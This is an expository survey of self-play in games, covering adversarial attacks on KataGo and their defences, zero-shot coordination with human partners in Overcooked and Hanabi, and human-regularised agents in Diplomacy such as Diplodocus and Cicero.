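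Training this attacker took 14% of the computation used for KataGo. The attacker did not become a strong Go player, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On a public Go server, it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

The attackers themselves overfitted to their training opponent. For much of its training, the first attacker won more than 90% of its games against an older version of KataGo. As it specialised in beating the newest version, its win rate against the older one fell to about 22%, even though the older version was weaker.

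The ring attack sometimes worked on other programs too. Without further training, the second attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, which had each learned separately by self-play. These win rates are low, but a beginner would normally win none of these games, and the attacker was choosing its moves as if it were playing KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, did far better by learning the strategy from the attacker's games and using it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played solid, ordinary Go against a later KataGo in July 2026 and needed a two-stone head start to win 2–1, as 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

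### Why the zero-sum guarantee did not help

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so an equilibrium policy would win at least half its games against any opponent, provided the players take each colour equally often. The attacker won 97.3% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which put KataGo 47.3 percentage points below that 50% baseline. The largest possible gap is 50 points, and the measured gap is a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability because a better attacker might win more often.

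Self-play would not have revealed the gap, because any program wins half its games against itself. Researchers can check that the program beats its older versions, but those versions are a tiny sample of all possible opponents and play very similarly.

Self-play also provides almost no training signal for correcting rare mistakes. Suppose a program plays perfectly except in one kind of position, which it always loses and which comes up in one self-play game in 100,000. Correcting the mistake would change the results of at most 0.001% of its training games. But an opponent that can steer every game into that position would win every time, so the program is as exploitable as possible even though it plays almost perfectly in self-play.

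The proofs that self-play reaches an equilibrium rely on assumptions that KataGo's training doesn't meet. In fictitious play, each new policy is the best response out of all possible policies, so it would use the ring attack if that were the best way to win. KataGo's training instead makes many small improvements to its current policy, and a half-learned ring attack loses to a strong player. KataGo would therefore have to play many bad games before the attack worked, and self-play discourages this.

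Like KataGo, a copy of AlphaZero had a large weakness. Wang and colleagues cite an attack that won 90% of games against it when it did not search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Training such attackers is slow. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computation and looks for game situations an agent handles badly without training an opponent.

### Three defences and their new attackers

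KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded to the ring attack in December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still used the ring attack, in a slightly different form.

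*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and also tried two other defences. It evaluated each defence by training new attackers against the finished network. The table also includes the result from May 2023.

| Defended network | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation, as a share of the defender's |
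|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
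| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. When it tries to capture one back, a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. Wu added examples of this attack and the newer ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, but Tseng and colleagues found another ring attack that worked against the May version.

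For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training an attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest frozen attacker and the rest against itself, and then a new attacker trained against the updated KataGo. KataGo learned to beat each attacker without forgetting how to beat the earlier ones. But the ninth attacker won 59% of its games against the final network at 4,096 visits, and 42% at 65,536.

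They also trained a separate attacker that had never played the networks from the earlier rounds. It won 81% of its games against the final network when that network used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The rounds of training therefore made KataGo harder to exploit when it searched longer, but they also made it weaker in ordinary games. With equal search, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the defended one.

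As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play. A transformer can relate distant points on the board directly, whereas each layer of KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that a convolutional network might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large rings. The transformer reached about the level of top professionals, but an attacker with extra training beat it in 78% of games. That attacker had used more computation in total than the transformer, mostly in its earlier training against KataGo.

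Even the original attacker, which had never played the transformer before, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid of the convolutional and transformer designs against the ring attacker. Tseng and colleagues describe this hybrid as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable to some ring positions.

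KataGo's update log shows that self-play training has continued since these tests, with strong new networks in March and April 2026. A transformer version followed in the summer, and the Go analysis service AI Sensei has adopted it (*transformers are here better analysis for everyone*). The 2024 win rates do not apply to these networks, which are stronger and have trained for longer. Still, the earlier transformer's losses are a reason not to assume that the new design solves the problem.

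### Missing experience or poor generalisation

One explanation for the ring weakness is that KataGo never had to deal with such positions in training. Large rings are rare in normal Go, and a copy of KataGo is unlikely to play badly for a hundred moves to build one. The same weakness appeared in several programs trained separately, and in both kinds of network, which suggests that their shared training method is the cause. The first defence also fits this explanation, because the network learned to stop the original attacker once a very small share of its training games contained ring positions.

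The other explanation is that these networks generalise badly, whichever opponents they train against. KataGo had trained on ring positions for well over a year when the attack of May 2024 succeeded with a larger, more oblong ring. The nine attackers in the second defence also varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. A person would see these differences as minor, and the correct response is the same each time, but KataGo had to learn it again for each variation.

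Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence of a faulty rule inside the network. They changed the colour of a single stone to break a ring. This did not affect which groups were safe, who was winning or what the best move was, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The difference in evaluation was concentrated in a few parts of the network's 26th layer, and training on ring positions had altered the same parts.

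The two explanations are compatible. Self-play explains well why a faulty rule survived millions of games, since nothing in those games exposed it, but not why examples of the attack corrected the rule only for similar rings. The evidence for poor generalisation is stronger here, but it is limited because the examples were not very varied. In the nine-round experiment, each attacker was a further-trained version of the one before, and all nine used rings. Training against such similar opponents may not show what the network could learn from more diverse ones.

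Researchers could separate the two causes by training the same network from the start against a wider range of opponents, for instance with policy-space response oracles, which Tseng and colleagues suggest but did not try. If the weakness disappeared, self-play would be the main cause. If new kinds of ring still beat the network, the cause would lie more in how it generalises. This would be difficult because finding good attackers takes so much computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

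## Overcooked: training partners for cooperating with people

In a cooperative game, unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, one player's mistakes hurt both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the agent chooses a move that earns it 8 points if the person replies well, but 1 point, the worst result in the game, if the person replies badly.

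Self-play prepares an agent for a partner who plays exactly as it does, but people rarely play that way. Carroll and colleagues built a cooking game to measure how much this difference matters.

### The kitchen and its conventions

The game is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them. Most later studies use the same five kitchens:

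- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily get in each other's way.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate room, one better placed for filling pots and the other for delivering soup.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop in which two cooks walking in opposite directions block each other.
- Forced Coordination gives one cook the ingredients and dishes and the other the pots and delivery point, so neither can make soup alone.
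- Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a counter, where passing onions across is faster than carrying them round.

In Coordination Ring, clockwise and anticlockwise work equally well as long as both cooks go the same direction, so separate training runs can settle on different conventions. Two people would probably sort this out after a collision or two, but an agent that has only met partners who go the same direction it does has had no reason to learn how. Researchers call cooperation between partners who have never practiced together zero-shot coordination.

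### A model of human play as a training partner

Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained with three kinds of partner. The first learned by self-play. The second came from population-based training, in which three agents learned together in every pairing, and the method regularly replaced the worst one with a slightly altered copy of the best. The third learned with a model of human play as its partner.

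To build this model, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a network to predict what a person would do in each situation, a technique called behaviour cloning. They used half of the games for the training partner and the other half for a second model, the human proxy, which they kept for testing. In four of the five kitchens, the agent began with self-play and gradually switched to training with the human model. Without the initial self-play, it tended to let the model do all the cooking.

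The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves. When paired with the human proxy, they struggled even to match the behaviour-cloned model, which imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better. An agent trained with the proxy did better still, so some of the remaining shortfall came from differences between the two models of people.

Each of sixty people then played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01) was statistically significant. These figures leave out 41 games, including many in which people mainly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over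 self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

The self-play agents had rigid habits. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot and waited there while a person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they kept walking into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and usually carried onions in the same direction as the person.

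People can learn to work around such habits, which probably explains why the differences were smaller with people than with the proxy. In Cramped Room, self-play agents always took the same route to deliver soup, and people learned to keep clear of it. The human model never adapts in this way, so an agent trained with it cannot learn to take advantage of a partner who does. The model also imitated people poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and the agent trained with it gained less there. Human games can also be used to keep self-play close to human play, as researchers tried in Diplomacy.

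### The lever game and other-play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a much simpler game to show why agents trained by self-play fail with new partners. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The levers have no labels, so the players can tell them apart only by their rewards.

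In self-play, a pair settles on one of the nine levers worth 1 and gets the highest possible score in training. Each of the nine is equally likely, so players from different pairs match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 every time if both chose the distinctive lever, but self-play doesn't lead them to it because a pair that trains together scores higher with any of the other nine.

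Other-play changes what the agent maximises. If J(π₁, π₂) is the expected return of two policies playing together, self-play looks for the pair with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over every relabelling φ of the game. A relabelling swaps things that the rules treat identically, such as two levers that both pay 1. In practice, each player sees the game through its own relabelling, drawn at random at the start of every episode.

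Suppose the agent's policy is to pull the third lever, which pays 1. After relabelling, its partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the policy earns 1/9 on average. Relabelling never moves the 0.9 lever, because no other lever has the same payoff, so a policy that chooses it earns 0.9. Training therefore rewards the agent for choosing the lever that works with strangers.

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give limited hints about colour or number. Agents trained by self-play develop private codes that other agents can misread. In one pair, the first agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and the second took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play shuffles the colours separately for each player, so a code that depends on one colour stops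 working.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is safe to play or discard. This encourages agents to rely on what the hints reveal. Card prediction improved scores with unfamiliar partners slightly more than other-play did, and the two worked best together.

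Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its cross-play score was a large overestimate of how well it would do with people.

Other-play requires someone to identify the symmetries beforehand, and some codes still work after the symmetries are shuffled. One Hanabi agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are swapped. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) proved that other-play can fall short in a two-stage version of the lever game, because separate runs may choose different solutions that it rates equally, and proposed a tie-breaking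 rule. According to *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a simpler approach, ordinary self-play with an unusually large reward for less predictable moves, achieved the best cross-play score between separate runs in Hanabi.

### Fictitious co-play

In the lever game, players choose once and cannot react to each other, but in Overcooked an agent can watch which way its partner walks and follow. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) proposed fictitious co-play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. This method trains an agent with a varied pool of partners so that it learns to adapt.

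1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed, so that they can settle on different conventions.
2. Keep three frozen copies of each: an untrained one, one that has reached half of its final score, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners with different levels of skill, at no extra training cost.
3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible with the whole pool, drawing a partner at random for each game. The partners are frozen, so only the new agent can adapt.

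This would not solve the lever game. The finished partners would all choose levers worth 1, so the best response to them would also be a lever worth 1. Hu and colleagues had tried training populations of agents in Hanabi and found that the agents did badly in cross-play.

Strouse and colleagues had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games of Overcooked with agents trained in different ways. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups on average than teams with a self-play agent, an agent trained with a human model, or one from a population of 32 agents that had learned together (p < 0.001 for each comparison). People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to all three, although the preference over the human-model agent was only just significant (p = 0.047).

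People preferred the human-model agent to the agent from the jointly trained population even though the two delivered similar numbers of soups, so the scores didn't measure everything people cared about.

The jointly trained population was as large as fictitious co-play's set of separately trained agents, but far less varied. Agents that learn together in a cooperative game all gain by adopting the same convention, whereas agents trained separately can remain different.

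Strouse and colleagues also trained a version without the untrained and half-trained partners. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in a longer game with three kinds of held-out partner.

| Held-out partner | Full pool | Finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Human model | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The last row is the easiest to explain, because the full pool contains similar untrained agents. But the early copies also more than doubled the score with the human model and made a significant difference with real people. Training with only four agents and their early copies led to 8.4 deliveries with the human model, compared with 4.7 after training with 32 finished agents. Variation in skill therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of separately trained partners. Adding more than 32 agents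 brought little further benefit.

The pool also lacked some kinds of partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, in which a person wanted to make tomato soup. The fictitious co-play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. Self-play partners learn only to raise the score, so a pool of them gives an agent little practice with someone who dislikes onions.

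### Unfamiliar situations or incompatible conventions

Untrained partners wander about and leave things in odd places, so an agent that trains with them learns to cope with a messy kitchen. They may have helped for this reason, which has little to do with conventions. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that most failures with new partners in Overcooked come from such unfamiliar situations.

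They first separated the two causes in a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button can light either of two bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the pet determines which one lights. Bob sees the lit bulb and guesses the pet. He doesn't need to know which button Alice prefers, because whether the bulb's number is odd or even always identifies the pet. But agents trained by self-play failed with new partners, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

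A drop in score with a new partner is therefore weak evidence of incompatible conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) points out that even when conventions cause the drop, it does not show what those conventions were.

To test Overcooked itself, Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play agents in each kitchen. At intervals, they had the agents play in every pairing, saved every tenth position, and used those positions as starting points for further self-play. This let each agent practise in situations that unfamiliar partners would create, even though it trained only with itself.

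| Kitchen | Self-play: own partner | Self-play: stranger | Added starting positions: own partner | Added starting positions: stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The added positions more than doubled scores with unfamiliar partners in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. In Forced Coordination, they reduced the gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners by 87%. This is strong evidence that unfamiliar situations cause much of the failure. But the gap shrank by only 40% in Coordination Ring, the kitchen where the choice of direction matters most. The test also favours the method somewhat, because the same ten agents supplied the starting positions and were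 then paired with each other as unfamiliar partners.

Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation in 2019. Part of their evidence against it came from a planning program that could work out a good joint plan from any position, so no position was unfamiliar to it. In the two kitchens where they could run it, the program still did much worse with the human proxy than with itself, largely because it planned for a partner that moved as efficiently as possible. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found evidence for both causes in a study with 25 people. The participants followed several conventions in Coordination Ring, and the most successful agent knew more of these conventions and coped better with departures from them.

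Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original kitchens are a poor test of coordination, and designed new ones in which only one cook can see which recipe to make. In the first, that cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other, but pressing it loses points. The second has no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct. In the third, the other cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points.

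| How the recipe can become known | Self-play: own partner | Self-play: stranger | Added starting positions: stranger | Other-play: stranger | Fictitious co-play: stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Result of delivery | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Partner's ingredients | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

Self-play agents developed private signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. Practice from more positions does not teach a stranger what such a signal means, and it helped much less in the first two kitchens than in the third, where players can tell the recipe from the ingredients. Fictitious co-play did best with strangers in the first two kitchens, but it scored low even with copies of itself. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small pool of training partners for it and think a larger one might help.

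### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

If unfamiliar situations are much of the problem, an agent might learn to handle new partners by training in many kitchens. Carroll and colleagues suggested this in 2019, and Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested it in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). They trained agents by ordinary self-play in kitchens randomly generated by a program that can produce more than 10¹⁷ of them, and held the five original kitchens out of training.

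An agent that always trains in one kitchen can learn a fixed sequence, such as walking to the third square from the left and picking something up. That sequence no longer works in a new kitchen, where the agent has to find the onions and the pot first. It therefore has more reason to respond to what it sees, including where its partner is.

In cross-play, the agents trained in many kitchens did better on average in the five original kitchens than agents trained in those kitchens by self-play or fictitious co-play. All methods used the same number of training steps. The agents trained by fictitious co-play in a single kitchen scored 0 in 100 new kitchens, so training with varied partners had not prepared them to cook elsewhere.

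Eighty people played with the agents in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The agent trained in many kitchens had not practised in either of these, but it scored higher with people than the fictitious co-play agent, which had. It scored lower than E3T, which had also practised in both. E3T is a form of self-play that makes the training partner's moves partly random and trains an extra network to predict them. People nevertheless rated the agent trained in many kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and they collided with it less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent may have lost points by giving way when people played badly.

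Varying the environment does not remove every convention. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a game where two players earn a reward by meeting at either of two goals. An agent trained by self-play with many goal positions handled new positions well, but when the partner was also new, its score dropped to about half that of an agent trained with both varied positions and varied partners.

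For Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues built a pool from six self-play agents that had each trained in many kitchens, keeping early, middle and late copies of each. They then trained a new agent with this pool, again across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires predicting what the partner will do. Jha and colleagues had earlier combined varied partners and kitchens with a standard network, without good results. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, cross-play scores clearly fell, so the training partners alone do not explain the improvement.

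In a test with 73 people, again in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the combined method scored higher than five others, including fictitious co-play and self-play in many kitchens. People also rated it the most adaptable. The test did not include E3T, the strongest scorer in the 2025 study, so it is unclear whether the combined method would beat it.

The agent's behaviour changed with its partner's skill. In one situation, it held an onion near two unfinished pots. With a skilled partner, it usually used the closer pot, which needed two more onions, and the partner could add the last one. With a beginner, it more often went to the pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

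Short tests with strangers also leave out what partners learn over time. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved over repeated games as they worked out shared strategies. Teams of one person and one AI agent stayed at about the same level throughout, even though the people took on more of the deliveries.

Language models can also play without any training in the game. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) tested a language model agent that estimates how far its partner reasons about what others are thinking, and adjusts its own play to match. In Overcooked, it coordinated better than versions that assumed a fixed level of reasoning did, both with a simple planning program and with an agent from population-based training. It usually classified both partners as players who do not reason about others. For the agent from population-based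 training, it gave this classification 80% of the weight under one estimation rule and 55% under another.

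## Diplomacy: self-play agents among players who follow human habits

Unlike the two cooks in Overcooked, who share a goal, the seven players in the board game Diplomacy compete for control of Europe. But each needs help from some of the others to make much progress, so an agent has to compete and cooperate with the same players.

### Why allies have to match

The map has 75 locations, of which 34 are supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one unit for each. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright. On each turn, all players write orders for their units in secret and reveal them together. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring location, or support another unit, including another player's. In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn. No-press Diplomacy has no messages, so players can signal only through their moves.

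Support matters because one unit cannot push out another on its own. Suppose France and Germany each have a unit next to Belgium, where England has one. The attack succeeds only if one of them moves in and the other supports that move. If both move, or both support, England stays. The rules don't specify which of them should move in. Copies of one agent can succeed every time with either arrangement, but as in the game of matching A or B, agents that learned opposite arrangements fail when they play together, however good their tactics are.

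When a game ends in a draw, a player's score is the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. If four players survive with 10, 8, 8 and 8 centres, the leader scores 34% and the others 22% each. The scores in a game always add up to 100%, so an equal share for each of the seven players is 14.3%. This makes the game zero-sum, but the guarantee for equilibrium play holds only in zero-sum games with two players.

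### DORA with two players and with seven

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without data from human games. A player can have 17 units with about 26 possible orders each, so DORA can't consider every combination of orders.

1. One network proposes up to 50 sets of orders for each player.
2. A second network estimates how good the resulting positions are, and the program uses these estimates to find an approximate equilibrium for that turn.
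3. The program changes the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time, and adds any new set of orders that would do better against the equilibrium. This is a version of the double oracle method.
4. The agent usually plays the equilibrium. The first network learns to propose its orders, and the second learns to predict its value.

The researchers first tested the method on a two-player variant, France against Austria. Five leading players of the variant, including the top-ranked one, could practise against DORA before playing 26 games against it. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after correcting for luck in its own random choices.

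DORA's play was superhuman but still far from an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent solely to beat a frozen copy of DORA, and it won 90.5% of its games. It still won 85.8% when DORA also searched for extra orders during play. Self-play in Go had also produced an agent that beat the best human players but lost to an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

With seven players, the choice of opponents mattered much more. The table shows the average score of one agent playing against six copies of another. DipNet is a network that imitates human players. SearchBot also learned from human games, but looks one turn ahead before it moves. The human-initialised agent started from networks trained on human games and then trained by self-play.

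| Single agent | Six others | Single agent's score | Points above or below 14.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% | +8.5 |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% | −3.3 |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% | −14.3 |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% | −13.2 |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% | −6.8 |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% | −11.1 |
| Human-initialised | SearchBot | 36.3% | +22.0 |
| SearchBot | Human-initialised | 0.5% | −13.8 |
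| Human-initialised | DORA | 3.2% | −11.1 |
| DORA | Human-initialised | 2.2% | −12.1 |

DORA did well among the weak DipNet players but scored less than an equal share (14.3%) among SearchBots. A lone SearchBot did even worse among six DORAs, so poor skill alone can't explain DORA's result. If one were simply the better player, it should have scored above 14.3% when it played alone against six of the other.

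The two runs of DORA used the same method with different random seeds, yet each did badly among copies of the other. This cross-play result suggests that each run had learned its own way of cooperating, although some of the poor performance may come from unfamiliar positions, as in Overcooked.

Starting the agent from human games helped, but the benefit faded with more self-play. The human-initialised agent scored 36.3% among SearchBots after 50,000 training updates and 28.4% after 300,000. Throughout its self-play, a frozen network that imitated people proposed the moves. When the researchers let that network learn from self-play as well, the agent scored only 20.5% after 100,000 updates. Further self-play evidently moved the agent away from habits that worked with human-like players.

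### A penalty for leaving human play

One remedy is to keep a model of human play in the calculation permanently. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, gave each player a modified goal:

expected value − λ × (distance from the human model)

The human model is a network trained to predict people's moves, like the imitation-trained partners in Overcooked. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the player's probabilities match the model's and grows as they differ more. The number λ determines how heavily the player is penalized for departing from human play.

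If τ(a) is the human probability of action a and Q(a) is its value, the best policy under this goal is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

The symbol ∝ means that the results must be divided by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so Q(a) − λ ln(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives the rule.

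Suppose people choose the first of two actions 90% of the time and the second 10%, but the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. The first action's weight is 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9, whatever λ is. The second action's weight is 0.1 × exp(1/λ).

| λ | Weight of first action | Weight of second action | Probability of second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.111 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.272 | 23.2% |
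| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.739 | 45.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2,203 | 99.96% |

With a large λ, the agent copies people almost exactly. With a small one, it nearly always takes the more valuable action.

The rule helps most with conventions when the two actions are equally valuable. The exponential factors then cancel, and the agent keeps the human odds of nine to one at any λ. In the Belgian example, the penalty breaks the tie in favour of the human habit. The agent can still depart from human play where people make serious mistakes.

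The value of an action depends on what the other six players do, and they choose by the same rule. The program therefore computes all the policies together by repeatedly updating each player's choice against the others' average behaviour so far.

Jacob and colleagues used this rule to choose moves during games, without self-play training. With λ = 0.1, their agent predicted human moves about as well as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that network. With λ = 0.001, it was stronger and more human-like than the same search without a penalty. DORA's most likely order matched the human player's only 29.1% of the time.

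These values of λ are small because most single turns change the expected score very little. If one action is worth one percentage point more than another, their values differ by 0.01. At λ = 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of choosing the better action by exp(0.1), or about 1.1. At λ = 0.001, it multiplies them by exp(10), or about 22,000.

### Diplodocus in a tournament with people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built the penalty into self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. They trained the human model on about 46,000 online games, using only moves by the better half of the players, and kept that model fixed while Diplodocus learned.

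Each player in the self-play games drew its own λ at random, so the agent met some players who followed human habits closely and others who followed them loosely. Diplodocus-Low trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1.

In the tournament, both versions assumed that the other players' λ could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1, but after the first turn they chose their own moves with a λ of 0.0001. They could therefore expect others to follow human habits without having to do the same. On the first turn they stayed closer to human play, which made their openings more varied and recognisable.

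The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. In each game, one agent played against six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Four agents played 50 games each, including DORA, which was retrained for the comparison, and BRBot, which had learned an approximate best response to the frozen human model. BRBot therefore shows what training against a fixed opponent achieves with the same human data. The ranks below are based on Elo and cover the 43 participants, human or agent, who played at least five games.

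| Agent | Training opponents | Average score | Standard error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Copies kept near human play | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Copies kept near human play, some very loosely | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot | Frozen human model | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | Copies, without human data | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

The person who ranked second averaged 25% over 13 games. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not prove Diplodocus was better than the best people. The order of Diplodocus and BRBot is also uncertain, because the four-point gap between them is smaller than its standard error of nearly six. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is almost three times its standard error. An organiser's mistake also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

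A larger test without people separated the methods more clearly. In a mixed pool of human-like agents, the two Diplodocus versions scored 29% and 28%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%. But five of the eight agents in that pool used the same penalised rule, so Diplodocus had an advantage in predicting them.

The researchers attribute BRBot's weaker results to overfitting. The imitation network blunders more than people do, and an agent that trains only against it can learn to rely on those blunders. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which. One found that BRBot offered support to almost everybody, which made its offers meaningless. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, and another called it very weak.

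### Cicero and later language models

The next agent, Cicero, added negotiation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, combined a planning program with a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games. The planner used the penalised rule, with human probabilities that depended on the conversation as well as the board. It chose orders for Cicero and plausible orders for the other player, and the language model wrote a message to fit that plan. Filters then removed many messages that were nonsensical or revealed too much.

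The rule also helped Cicero anticipate broken promises. If a rival agreed to withdraw, the human model made withdrawal more likely in Cicero's prediction. But if attacking would have been much better for the rival, the value term shifted the prediction back towards an attack. Cicero did not need to judge separately whether the message was honest.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022, against 82 people who were not told that those games included an AI agent. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Its score was 1.8 times an equal share among seven players, which is a better comparison than the opponents' average because a high score for one player automatically lowers the average of the other six. Cicero's planner considered only how messages would affect the current turn, so it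 could not plan to build trust over a whole game.

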